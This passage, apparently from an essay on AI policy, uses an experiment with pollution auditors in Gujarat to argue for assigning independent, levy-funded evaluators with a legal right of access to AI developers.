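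California's advisers have suggested that officials assign evaluators to companies, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this could work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much assigning the auditors contributed.

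Copying the whole scheme for AI would be difficult. Few people can repeat a test on an unreleased model the way a second inspector can remeasure a chimney. Qualified evaluators are also too scarce to assign freely, and barring them from working at two laboratories at once would make the shortage worse. The state could start by paying evaluators from a levy on developers and giving them a legal right of access, so that a company could no longer punish a critical report by ending the relationship.
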